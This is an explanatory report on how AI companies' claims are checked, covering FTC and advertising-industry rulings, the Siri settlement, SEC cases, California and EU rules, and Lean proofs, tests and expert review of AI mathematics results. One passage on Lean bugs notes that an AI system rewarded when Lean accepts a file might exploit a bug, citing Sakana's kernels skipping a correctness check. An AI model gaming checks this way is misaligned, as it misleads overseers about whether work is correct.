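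A demand for documents is not an accusation, and nothing public suggests that the FTC is looking into claims about mathematics or biology. But the FTC can now compare what the companies told customers with the companies' own records, which outsiders have rarely been able to do. If a company's marketing described safeguards that its engineers knew were unreliable, the FTC could apply the same legal test as in Workado's case.

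### The advertising industry's own rulings

Most disputed advertisements never reach the FTC. The American advertising industry set up the National Advertising Division (NAD) in 1971 to review advertisements, and it opened its first inquiries involving AI in 2024, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2024* (2025). The NAD cannot fine companies, but they usually follow its recommendations. If a company refuses, the NAD can refer it to the FTC.

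In April 2025 the National Advertising Division (NAD) ruled on Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for the iPhone. Apple's web page had the words "Available Now" above a list of features, some of which arrived months after the phones went on sale. BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Recommends Apple Discontinue or Modify Availability Claims* (2025) reports that the NAD found that the claim was unsupported when Apple first made it and that the page's footnotes were too hard to notice. Apple disagreed but said it would follow the recommendations.

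The National Advertising Division (NAD)'s *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) is more useful for understanding AI claims because it examines the evidence in detail. Microsoft had claimed that 67, 70 and 75 percent of users of Copilot, its AI assistant for office software, "say they are more productive" after progressively longer periods of use. It based this on a survey of 885 business users. The NAD accepted that the survey showed people felt more productive, but found that it did not support a claim with such exact figures, even with the word "say" in it. Users knew that Copilot was supposed to save them time, which may have influenced their answers.

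The NAD was more lenient about an omission. Microsoft did not say next to its claims that Copilot could only summarise documents of up to about 80,000 words, but the NAD did not object because the company's records showed that users seldom exceeded Copilot's limits. An omission can therefore be harmless in law when it makes little difference to actual customers. Omitting the number of failed attempts behind a demonstration would be harder to excuse, because that number affects what every customer can expect.

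Microsoft withdrew five other figures during the inquiry, including the claims that users finished everyday tasks 29 percent faster and saved 420 hours a day, and the NAD accepted the withdrawal without reviewing them. According to BBB National Programs, Apple and Google avoided rulings in the same way, Apple on its video of a "More Personal Siri" and Google on its Gemini video, which people can still watch alongside the blog post explaining how Google made it. This procedure removes questionable claims quickly, but it also lets a company avoid a public finding on whether they were true, so anyone who relied on the 29 percent figure still doesn't know whether it was right.

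### The Siri lawsuits

Customers can also sue. In 2024 Apple advertised a more capable version of Siri, its voice assistant, for that autumn's iPhones, but the features weren't ready when the phones went on sale. Peter Landsheft sued in March 2025 on behalf of buyers, arguing that Apple's claims had led them to overpay, according to The Daily Record's *Apple settles lawsuit over late Siri AI features for $250M* (2026). The buyers' lawyers said the features "did not exist at the time, do not exist now", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Apple agrees to $250 mln settlement over AI Siri claims* (2026).

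Apple agreed in May 2026 to pay $250 million without admitting wrongdoing. A judge gave the settlement preliminary approval in July and will hold the final hearing on 24 February 2027. *What is the Apple Siri settlement?* (Lake, 2026) reports that buyers will receive $25 to $95 per phone if few enough of them claim. It also reports that the plaintiffs' experts estimated the overpayment at $61.06 per phone.

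The settlement is large compared with the FTC's penalties but small compared with the alleged harm. The newsletter TidBITS estimated that about 37 million phones were eligible. If buyers overpaid by $61.06 per phone, the total would be about $2.3 billion, nine times what Apple agreed to pay. Apple did not accept that estimate, and a court might have awarded much less. But if the estimate was roughly right, the advertisements would have been profitable even after the settlement.

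The buyers' case against Apple was unusually strong because the company had advertised specific features for one product, those features were plainly missing, and each customer had a receipt. A customer who subscribes to a chatbot after watching an edited video would find it much harder to show how much money they lost because of what the video left out.

Apple's shareholders brought a separate case, which the company was still trying to have dismissed in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Apple settles the consumer Siri lawsuit for $250m*. Their complaint is about the value of their shares, so they do not need to have bought an iPhone.

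### Claims to investors

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of shares and investment advice, began bringing cases about AI washing in 2024.

| Company | What it claimed | What the authorities found or alleged | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, an investment adviser | Its AI used clients' data to choose investments | It had not built the system it described | $225,000 penalty |
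| Global Predictions, an investment adviser | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | It could not support the claim | $175,000 penalty |
| Presto Automation, a listed restaurant-technology company | Its AI removed the need for staff to take drive-through orders | People had to help with the vast majority of orders | Order to stop, with no fine |
| Nate, a private shopping start-up | Its app used AI to complete online purchases | Contractors completed them by hand | Civil and criminal fraud charges against its founder in 2025 |

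The cases are mostly about whether the AI existed or did the work, which investigators can establish from a company's records. None of them depended on whether a real system was as good as its demonstration suggested. The Nate case shows that unlisted companies can also face fraud charges, because the law against securities fraud protects their investors too. Nate's founder had raised more than $40 million.

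Fraud is hard to prove because investors must show that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. When Alphabet's shares fell after Bard's error about the telescope, investors who lost money would have had little chance of winning a lawsuit, since nobody suggested that Google made the mistake on purpose.

A stricter rule applies when a company first sells shares to the public. It must file a registration statement describing its business, as Anthropic did publicly on 26 October 2026. If that document contains a material false statement, investors can recover their losses from the company without proving intent. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable, unless they investigated reasonably and believed the statement was true. This gives outside directors and banks a strong reason to check the developer's claims, and they can demand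 documents that no outside mathematician or journalist would see.

The rule covers only statements in the filing and related sales documents. If Anthropic repeats in those documents that its agents "autonomously discovered" an enzyme system, its bankers would have good reason to read the session transcripts. If the claim appears only in a blog post, the ordinary fraud rule applies.

Once a developer is listed on a stock exchange, any public statement, including an employee's post, can affect its share price. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that investors can usually sue as a group without proving that each of them read the false statement, because the market price reflects public information. Predictions have more protection than statements of fact. A 1995 law protects a listed company's forecasts if they come with meaningful warnings, so an executive who wrongly predicts AGI within two years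 would probably escape liability. The law does not protect forecasts made in an initial public offering.

A stock market listing could also make a developer's announcements vaguer. Courts usually treat general optimism as too vague for investors to rely on, so a cautious lawyer may prefer "a major advance" to a success rate that critics could later dispute.

### Safety statements in California and claims in Europe

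California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, forbids developers of the largest models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, or about how they manage it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not misrepresent how they follow their published safety plans. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from these companies. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

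SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage in certain ways, such as when a model helps someone make a biological weapon. A false claim about an Erdős problem or a coding score would therefore not break this law.

It is harder to say whether the law covers exaggerated claims about dangerous abilities. When Anthropic said that its Mythos model was better than most security experts at finding software flaws, it was describing an ability that could contribute to a serious cyberattack. SB 53 forbids misleading statements about the risk, whether they make it seem smaller or larger. So if Michael Burry could prove that companies knowingly exaggerated the danger to impress investors, the law might apply. An attorney general seems unlikely to bring such a case, since the main worry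 behind the law was that companies would play danger down.

In the European Union, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids misleading consumers in ways likely to change their purchasing decisions. Its test resembles the American one, including the exception for exaggerations that nobody takes literally. Authorities can require a company to prove a factual claim and treat the claim as inaccurate if the proof is inadequate. For infringements that affect several countries, the maximum fine must be at least 4 percent of the company's turnover in those countries, so a first offence can cost far more than in the United States. Misleading claims aimed only at businesses fall under other rules.

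The EU's AI Act deals mostly with what developers tell regulators and business customers. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that includes test results, and must explain their models' capabilities and limitations to companies that build products on them. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for offences such as giving misleading information when the Commission requests documents. The Act doesn't require a launch video to be representative, but it could help indirectly, because a company that exaggerates in public must still keep an accurate account for officials, who could compare the two.

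### What suppliers tell public buyers

Governments that buy AI can ask for evidence before they pay. More than 300 American public bodies use the AI FactSheet, a form developed by the GovAI Coalition, a group of state and local governments. It has 23 open-ended questions for suppliers on topics such as training data and performance. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) analysed 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people who supplied or bought AI systems.

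Of the 39 forms, 21 gave no performance results, though 18 of these named or described a measure. Some of the other forms gave a figure, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", without describing the test. No supplier reported a result on a publicly available dataset, so buyers could not compare products. Suppliers were better at explaining what their systems were for, and 16 forms got the top mark for this.

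The interviews help explain the gaps. Suppliers often saw the form as a chance to stand out from competitors, partly because the coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable list. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product. Some officials cared more about whether a system would solve their problem than about how it worked. The coalition checked whether the forms were complete but generally not whether the answers were accurate.

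Kuehnert and colleagues also found that fear of legal trouble made suppliers less willing to share details, which is a side effect of the rules on deception. A company that writes "98 percent accurate" can face a case like Workado's, while "high accuracy" gives a regulator little to disprove. Giving no answer is safer still, unless the buyer insists on one.

The study did not find that suppliers lied, and its sample of systems sold to local governments may not represent the leading AI laboratories. Several people also valued the forms for starting conversations that later brought out better information. But a buyer who needs to compare products would do better to specify the test, require a figure and write the answer into the contract, so that a false answer has consequences.

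### A research claim with no product attached

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model, which was not for sale, had disproved the unit distance conjecture. The proof was correct, but the hypothetical case in which it was wrong is a useful test of how much the law could have done.

An FTC case would depend on whether the announcement was advertising, because the US constitution gives other speech much stronger protection. The FTC (2016) said it traditionally decides this using factors from a 1988 case against the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds. The company had published an advertisement, styled as an opinion article, about a scientific study of smoking and heart disease. A judge dismissed the FTC's complaint, but the commissioners revived it, finding that a company's discussion of science could count as commercial speech. They considered whether the message was a paid advertisement,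 referred to a product and its qualities, and served the company's economic interests.

OpenAI's announcement would meet only some of these conditions. The company benefits when people think its models are brilliant, but the announcement described a theorem, and nobody could buy the model. Kevin Weil's October 2025 post about Erdős problems would be a better target, because it named GPT-5, which customers were already paying for. If the FTC classified such a post as advertising, the rest of its case would be easier, because it would presume that the claim was material and could ask what evidence OpenAI had beforehand. But the FTC would probably not use its limited resources on a post that the author deleted within days, and it could do little beyond ordering the company not to repeat the mistake.

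Competitors can also sue over false advertising, but American courts are reluctant to judge scientific disputes. In 2013 a federal appeals court rejected a drug maker's suit against a rival over a journal article's conclusions on an unsettled question, treating them as opinions for scientists to debate. That reasoning would protect a disputed interpretation of an experiment better than a claim that a problem was "previously unsolved", which a literature search can disprove.

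Investors would have a claim only if the announcement mattered to the value of their shares and the company knew it was false or had been reckless. OpenAI had asked nine mathematicians to examine the proof, so it would have had a good defence on the second point even if they had all missed an error. It would be harder for OpenAI to defend the October 2026 manuscripts that nobody outside the company had checked, although it warned that some could have problems.

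Rules on research misconduct would not help much either. The US government's rules apply to research it funds, and they do not count honest error as misconduct. A company that pays for its own research can choose whether to investigate itself.

A false theorem is most likely to harm other researchers, such as a doctoral student who abandons a thesis topic because a company says it has solved the problem. The student would generally have no grounds to sue, because they did not buy a product or shares in response to the announcement.

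## Which checks catch which errors?

Legal penalties come late and don't apply to most research announcements, so accuracy depends mostly on technical and professional checks. A developer can run many of these before announcing anything. No single check covers all four questions a reader might ask about a claim, so a developer can pass one and still mislead people about something else.

| Check | Is it correct? | Is it new? | Is it typical? | Can outsiders repeat it? |
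|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Yes, once a person has confirmed the formal statement | No | No | They can rerun the proof check but not the search for the proof |
| Test with withheld answers | Yes, if the graders and the answer key are right | Partly, because the model cannot look the answer up | Yes, if every attempt counts | Only with access to the model |
| Review by outside experts | Usually | Often | No | No |
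| Count of attempts | No | No | Yes, if the count is honest | No |
| Published prompts and code | Helps others to check | Helps to trace sources | Partly | Yes, with access to the model |
| Log of corrections | Shows errors found so far | Shows credit added later | No | No |

All ten of OpenAI's August results had formal proofs, but Scientific American found specialists who recognised earlier work in two of them.

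### What a Lean certificate guarantees

If Lean accepts a file, the formal statement in it follows from the basic rules of logic, whoever wrote the proof. This is especially useful when the author is an AI system that can write convincing but wrong arguments.

Formal proofs used to take too much work for routine use. Formalising Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work, according to Hales (2026), *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. In September 2026 Anthropic's agents formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. By November they could do it in 30 hours, according to Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation*. OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to find their Navier–Stokes proof and another 17 to formalise it, according to a company statement that Willison quoted. In the simple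 model of checking, c has fallen far enough in mathematics that even a selfish developer would often find this check worthwhile.

Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the announcement. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, illustrates the problem in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) with a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Buzzard's code looks right at first glance, but the formal statement is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

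That mistake would do no harm, because nobody could prove the false statement. It would be more dangerous if the programmer had typed a condition that no number meets, such as n ≥ 3 and n < 3. Lean would then accept a very short proof, because a claim about no numbers has no exceptions, and the file would be valid without proving anything about Fermat's theorem.

An expert can spot such slips in two lines, but many modern theorems take far more to state. Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, lacks some of the definitions in the Hodge conjecture, so one attempt just to state the conjecture took more than 10,000 extra lines. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The start-up Axiom Math formalised its proof in November 2026, and the meaning of the final theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not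 met anyone who had carefully checked all of those definitions, and thought the strongest evidence for them was that Axiom's system proved the theorem. This is reasonable, because an error in the definition of one group would probably have left a real group off the list, making the theorem false and impossible to prove.

A certificate may also cover less than the paper. Of the 290 October results that OpenAI published with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38, or 13 percent, where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that has been open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is a corollary from later in the paper. OpenAI had made no false claim, since it described the code only as accompanying the papers, but a reader who saw "comes with Lean code" could easily have misunderstood it.

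OpenAI's latest result has the same gap. On 4 December 2026 the company disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which held that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere must also have the standard sphere's smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) explains that the Lean theorem covers one exception, which is enough to disprove the conjecture, while the six accompanying papers claim more, including that there are infinitely many exceptions.

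OpenAI's second argument for the disproof has no Lean proof yet. It uses tools that Kim Morrison helped invent as a research mathematician. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, joked that "maybe it is nonsense", then set up a public project to formalise it and invited readers to use their own AI systems to help. The conjecture is false even if this argument fails, but a mathematician who wants to use its method has to wait for the formalisation or read the proof closely.

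Even when a formal statement is right, the written proof may be wrong. An AI system translating a written argument into Lean may get around a faulty step by finding a different route to the same theorem, and Lean will accept that route without any sign that the original failed. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's formal Navier–Stokes proof does not correspond to the written one. The formal proof still establishes the theorem, but someone who borrows a step from the written version might be relying on something nobody has checked.

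Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop and which no algorithm can solve. Their result concerns all possible texts, and a specialist can still work out what a particular theorem means. The result is therefore a good reason to keep people involved, but a weak reason to doubt any one certificate.

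Lean can also have bugs, and Buzzard mentions a recent one in the part of the program meant to reject false proofs. Such a bug would matter more if an AI system wrote the proof, because a system rewarded when Lean accepts a file might learn to exploit it, much as Sakana's kernels skipped the correctness check.

Outsiders also need enough computing power to run the check. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory. Buzzard declined to make any claim about the work until the company lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The check therefore depended on the developer's hardware, though someone with their own large machine could repeat it without the company's help.

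### Errors in machine translations and in human papers

AI systems can quickly produce a lot of Lean code, some of it poor. In May 2026 researchers at Meta announced that they had formalised a large part of 26 mathematics textbooks. Hales included the project in a list of the year's milestones, but Quanta Magazine described the paper as "riddled with errors". Lean would have rejected an invalid step, so the errors were presumably in the translated definitions and theorems, or in steps the system had left unproved. A reader who knew only that the code compiled could not have found them.

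Specialists have been happier with later work. They accepted Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Johan Commelin, director of the Mathlib Initiative, called Axiom's results impressive. Even so, Commelin, Buzzard, Hales's colleague Jeremy Avigad and four others have warned against calls to formalise all of mathematics as fast as possible. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) argues that formalising it badly would probably cause lasting damage. Later proofs build on a library's definitions, so an unnoticed wrong definition can spread as the sign error in OpenAI's October manuscripts did.

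Human papers also contain errors. According to Quanta Magazine, Axiom found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers while formalising the classification of finite simple groups. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) also reports a problem in the published argument for one step, the Unbalanced Group Theorem. The team avoided the problem by taking a different route. Their project page lists 715 papers and books. If the 47 are among them, about 7 percent of this literature had at least one error that Axiom noticed.

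This is a useful baseline, but it can't be compared directly with the 2.4 percent of October manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew or repaired in four days. Formalisation checks every line, and most of those manuscripts had probably had few careful readers by then. The human errors had also remained for decades without invalidating the theorem, partly because many people had used the results and would have noticed a serious failure.

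A human proof can remain in doubt for more than a decade. In 2013 Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The first version had problems, and the repaired argument ran to more than 500 pages. A formal proof settled its correctness on 10 November 2026.

### An objection to the Connes result

Objections to checked proofs also need checking. One of OpenAI's August results disproved Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns infinite groups that meet two technical conditions, ICC and property (T). Mathematicians can build an object called a von Neumann algebra from any such group, and the conjecture held that two different such groups never produce the same algebra.

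OpenAI's counterexample uses two different groups with matching algebras. The algebras preserve how part of each group moves the points of a certain space, but not the rule for adding those points. They match because the movement is the same in both groups, even though the addition rules differ. The groups are different because one has elements that return to the identity only after four repetitions, and the other has none.

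In September J. L. Nielsen posted a paper on PhilArchive, an archive for philosophy papers, arguing that the disproof was invalid and the conjecture still open. A mathematician's social media post quoted its summary (theHigherGeometer (2026)). Nielsen traced the construction through 37,000 lines of OpenAI's Lean code, claimed to have found "two independent paths to failure", and wrote Lean proofs of both.

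No specialist appears to have accepted this argument or replied to it directly, but other work contradicts its conclusion. *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity* (Zhou, 2026) gives a different pair of groups that also disproves the conjecture. Zhou found the pair with help from GPT-5.6 Sol and had a draft proof by 27 July, before OpenAI's announcement. Zhou keeps the same groups of points and changes only how the rest of the group acts on them. Anthropic later published another pair in *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*. Even if Nielsen is right about OpenAI's groups, the conjecture would still be false.

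Zhou also describes OpenAI's groups as meeting both of the conjecture's conditions, and thanks three professors for comments on the paper. Zhou wrote this in August, so it is an independent reading of the result, not a reply to Nielsen. The reference site MathWorld now lists the conjecture as disproved and credits OpenAI (Weisstein, in *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*).

The dispute also shows why the formal statement matters. OpenAI and Nielsen both have Lean files, and Nielsen reported that the objection compiled with no errors or unproved steps. Unless Lean is broken, two valid proofs cannot contradict each other, so at least one file must prove something other than what its author described. Given the other counterexamples, the most likely explanation is that Nielsen's formal statements do not accurately describe OpenAI's construction.

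A similar thing happened after Anthropic's Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, credited mostly to Claude, on 20 November. Singal's *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* (2026) describes how many people shared one person's supposed refutation. But the community that maintains Lean and Mathlib had examined the code and declared its "full confidence" in the proof the day after the announcement, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). The proof relies largely on Mathlib, whose definitions people had already checked, so reviewers had much less to read than with the classification of finite simple groups. A developer that builds on a trusted library therefore makes its claim easier to confirm and a mistaken refutation easier to dismiss.

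### Tests with withheld answers

Many claims are about how good a model is, and no proof can settle those. The best check is often a test with unpublished answers, which the model can't find online or have seen in training. First Proof took this approach. In its first round, in February 2026, the organisers set ten problems from their own research, at least two of which had been open for years before they solved them. Everyone faced the same ten, so the number of problems attempted was public. The organisers also asked for complete proofs, which rules out lucky guesses but means specialists have to read every answer.

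OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems and published its answers on 14 February. Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reported that the company had at first thought its answer to problem 2 was probably correct. OpenAI concluded that it was wrong after the organisers published their commentary and other mathematicians analysed the answer. The company still thought that at least five of the ten answers were very likely correct and said that several others were under review.

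OpenAI employs good mathematicians, some of whom knew the fields well, but they still misjudged an answer they had examined and chosen to publish. If they can't always recognise a wrong proof, a company's own assessment is a poor substitute for outside graders, even when the company is sincere. OpenAI deserves credit for announcing the mistake prominently.

The first round was less informative about what the model typically does. For some problems, OpenAI staff chose the best of a few attempts to publish. They sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that had looked promising, and asked it to expand parts of a proof after experts had commented. The model was also still in training and improved during the exercise. It solved problems 9 and 10 first and, by OpenAI's estimate, at least three more later. The prompts OpenAI published were examples meant to "simulate" what its staff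 had typed, not a record of it. The company acknowledged that its process was less clean than a controlled evaluation requires.

The organisers tightened the grading in the second round by running it like a journal's peer review. The referees judged novelty and citations as well as correctness, so they could have caught an uncredited argument like the one in OpenAI's sphere-packing paper. A developer could still publicise only its system's best result, but readers could compare its claim with the referees' findings.

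A test can also have faulty questions or answers. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026), physicists reviewed six widely used physics tests and found that most of the audited answers marked wrong were not the model's mistake. Some reference solutions were incorrect and some questions were ambiguous. After the physicists corrected or removed the faulty questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose from 47.3 to 78.7 percent on one test and from 61.0 to 87.2 percent on another.

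The published scores here were far too low, whereas the usual concern with self-reported scores is that they may be too high. The size of the correction is uncertain. If the reviewers checked answers marked wrong more closely than answers marked right, they would have found more errors that hurt the model than errors that helped it. Removing faulty questions also changes the test, so the old and new scores do not cover the same set of problems.

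Withheld answers are useful for testing models only while they stay secret. First Proof's organisers published their solutions, so later models may have trained on them, and each new round needs new problems. A formal proof, by contrast, can be rechecked years later with little effort.

### Experts who review a result before its release

Outside experts can judge whether an idea is new and whether a result is important, which Lean can't. They can also warn a developer that its wording is misleading. In May OpenAI had nine mathematicians examine its disproof of the unit distance conjecture before announcing it, and in October it tried a different arrangement.

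On 26 October 2026 the company announced three more results. One concerns the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how small a set can be if it contains a line segment in every direction. Another is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which computer scientists use to estimate how long the hardest search problems must take. The last is about whether quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong nuclear force, exists as a mathematical theory.

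OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* says the company asked outside experts to be "shepherds" and organise groups to understand each result. The shepherds recommended a different way of releasing each one. This was an improvement on the release of 722 manuscripts three weeks earlier, when most papers had no outside readers. It also reduces OpenAI's control over who comments, because the company chose the shepherds but left them to organise the groups.

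But the publicity began before the review was finished. On 11 November, 16 days after the announcement, Quanta Magazine reported on the group of eminent physicists vetting OpenAI's work. The company had introduced its manuscripts as "three new discoveries" and, on the same page, described them as "a form of raw research data". Most readers would remember the claim of discoveries, even if a specialist noticed the qualification.

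The press moved much faster than the physicists. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Trumpet’s 3 More Math and Science Results*, covered the announcement the same evening and cheerfully admitted to having "zero idea what I'm talking about" on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Pearl carefully attributed the claims to OpenAI, which is about as much as a journalist could do in a few hours. If the experts later find a problem, readers will have seen the headlines weeks earlier.

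One way to avoid this is to wait for the experts. OpenAI may have feared that a rival would announce first, or it may have wanted other researchers to have the results immediately. It could have addressed both concerns by quietly posting dated manuscripts, which would have secured the credit, and delaying the press announcement until the groups had reported.

Even a group free to publish whatever it finds could not tell whether a result was typical of the model, because it sees only the successful runs.

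### Counting attempts and recording corrections

The developer has to supply that information. OpenAI did so in October, when it disclosed that its 372 groups of results came from about 4,000 problems. It had done so partly in September, when it said in the statement Willison quoted that it had run its model on every open Millennium Prize problem and "a few other high-impact problems". The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions, each with a $1 million prize, and six were open at the time. One solution out of at least six famous problems is an extraordinary success rate, though "a few" leaves the total vague.

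OpenAI also disclosed that its agents wrote about 300 billion tokens, the units of text that language models process, across all the problems, including about 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. Willison estimated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at public prices for GPT-6 Astra. At the same rate, the Navier–Stokes work alone would cost $6.5 million, so a reader who saw only the successful run would underestimate the cost of getting such a result by more than half. OpenAI used an internal model, and its actual costs are unknown.

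A count of attempts is useful only if readers know what counts as an attempt. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages about Navier–Stokes, which a developer could call one attempt or thousands. A report that gave the number of problems attempted, the number of separate runs on each and the total computing used would be much harder to misread than a single success rate.

Outsiders can't easily verify any of these numbers. A developer could make its count more believable by giving the list of problems to an outside body before starting work. If it feared rivals would learn its plans, it could instead publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the list, a short code that anyone could later compare with the list. It would also have to promise to reveal every list it registered. Otherwise, it could register ten and reveal only the most flattering one. Medical researchers have long registered trials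 in advance for much the same reason.

A public log of corrections lets people who relied on an early version see that something has changed, but it doesn't find errors. Axiom keeps a public page of errata for its formalisation, and OpenAI keeps its history file for the October manuscripts. A log also gives a careful developer a small reward, because customers and specialists can inspect its record of quick and honest corrections.

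Both kinds of disclosure require few resources, so the main obstacle is probably that they make a company look worse than competitors that disclose nothing. A rule or an agreement among developers would help because no company would be alone in publishing its failures.

### Who can disown a claim?

Sometimes an institution with authority over a piece of work announces that nobody should rely on it. In late 2024 an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) posted a preprint on more than 1,000 scientists at a materials company, reporting that those with an AI tool had discovered 44 percent more materials. Newspapers covered the finding, and the prominent MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor praised it.

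A computer scientist with experience of materials research raised doubts with Acemoglu and Autor in January 2025, and MIT began a confidential review. In May 2025 the university announced that it had no confidence in the source, reliability or validity of the data, or in the truth of the research. Acemoglu and Autor also disavowed the paper. MIT asked the journal considering the paper to drop it and asked the preprint server to withdraw it, which the server later did. The university did not publish its evidence, citing student privacy.

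In the MIT case, unlike most of the errors described so far, the doubts were about whether the data were genuine. The paper was also not a developer's announcement, although it supported a claim that AI companies like to make. MIT's disavowal worked because the university could question the student and ask for the data, and because much of the paper's credibility came from MIT's name, so readers paid attention when the university withdrew its support.

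A journal can retract a paper that it published, which is why *Nature* investigated Google's chip-design paper. A preprint server can remove a manuscript. But a company usually publishes its announcements on its own website and its manuscripts in its own repository, where only its own managers can take them down. Only they can order an internal review, and they would be investigating a claim that they had approved.

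Outsiders can publicly vouch for a claim, or decline to, if the evidence is public. The Lean community did this for the Riemann proof within a day. It could not have done the same for a claim about how much of the work Claude did on its own, because the code doesn't show that. An outside body could assess such a claim only if the company gave it access to prompts and records. A developer could agree in advance to give a university or scientific academy this access, along with the right to publish an unfavourable finding. The Princeton advisory group that OpenAI consulted about its October release might be a natural place to start, although advising a company on its rules is very different from auditing its claims.

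### The Leiden Declaration

Mathematicians have also tried to set common standards. About 60 people, including mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists, met at Leiden University in the Netherlands in September 2025 to discuss the use of machines in mathematical research. A smaller working group spent the next eight months drafting the Leiden Declaration (2026), which it published on 2 June with the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union, the discipline's main international body. More than 4,400 people have signed it.

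The working group objects to companies announcing results through press releases and blog posts, often without a paper or other information that specialists need. Companies make these announcements "on market timelines", before other mathematicians can evaluate the results. The group thinks the publicity tends to exaggerate the AI's role and understate the human work involved, and that it wrongly presents success on particular mathematical tasks as a measure of how well a commercial product reasons in general.

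OpenAI's August announcement, two months later, fits the complaint about human work quite well. The complaint about general reasoning is more debatable, because the same families of models that proved new theorems also improved quickly at programming and freelance work, so success in mathematics seems to be some evidence of other abilities. Still, the group is right that a company should demonstrate those abilities directly instead of leaving readers to infer them from a theorem.

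The Declaration says that collaborations between mathematicians and industry should meet at least the standards mathematicians expect of their colleagues, and must let employees and contributors speak openly about company policies. For an announcement, those standards would require the company to disclose the tools it used, have people take responsibility for correctness and citations, actively look for and credit earlier work, and submit the result for peer review. A press release could support this process but not replace it.

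The standards are not binding, and a company that breaks them faces no penalty. The working group admits that mathematicians have "no comparable role in the corporate decision-making" that increasingly affects their field. It directs most of its recommendations to people who might follow them. It advises mathematicians to consider a developer's conduct when choosing tools and partners, asks professional bodies to insist on peer-reviewed publication, and tells policymakers, under the heading "Don't believe the hype", to consult experts instead of relying on press releases.

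Journals and funding agencies could make some of these recommendations conditions of publication or funding. This would affect university researchers much more than developers. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts without needing a journal or a grant, so a journal's rules matter to it only if it wants the recognition a journal can give.

The Declaration has had some influence anyway. *Nature* endorsed it in an editorial later in June. In its August announcement, OpenAI expressed "deep respect and understanding" for people worried about AI's effect on mathematics, including those who had signed, according to the Leiden Declaration's *News*. Saying so required no change from the company, and the announcement still had the problems with credit that the working group had warned about. The shepherds in October were a more substantial response. OpenAI attributed the changes to its release process to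 feedback from academics but did not cite the Declaration as the reason, and the objections to its August and October releases would probably have been enough to prompt them.

Mathematicians may have more power through their endorsements. The Mathlib Initiative, which supports the library that many formal proofs depend on, endorsed the Declaration in September. Mathlib is free for anyone to use, so its maintainers can't stop a developer from building on it. But when Anthropic announced its Riemann proof, the public learned that it was correct partly from people in the same community, who said so the next day. They could refuse to examine a company's next big claim unless the company disclosed its prompts and number of attempts and properly credited earlier work.
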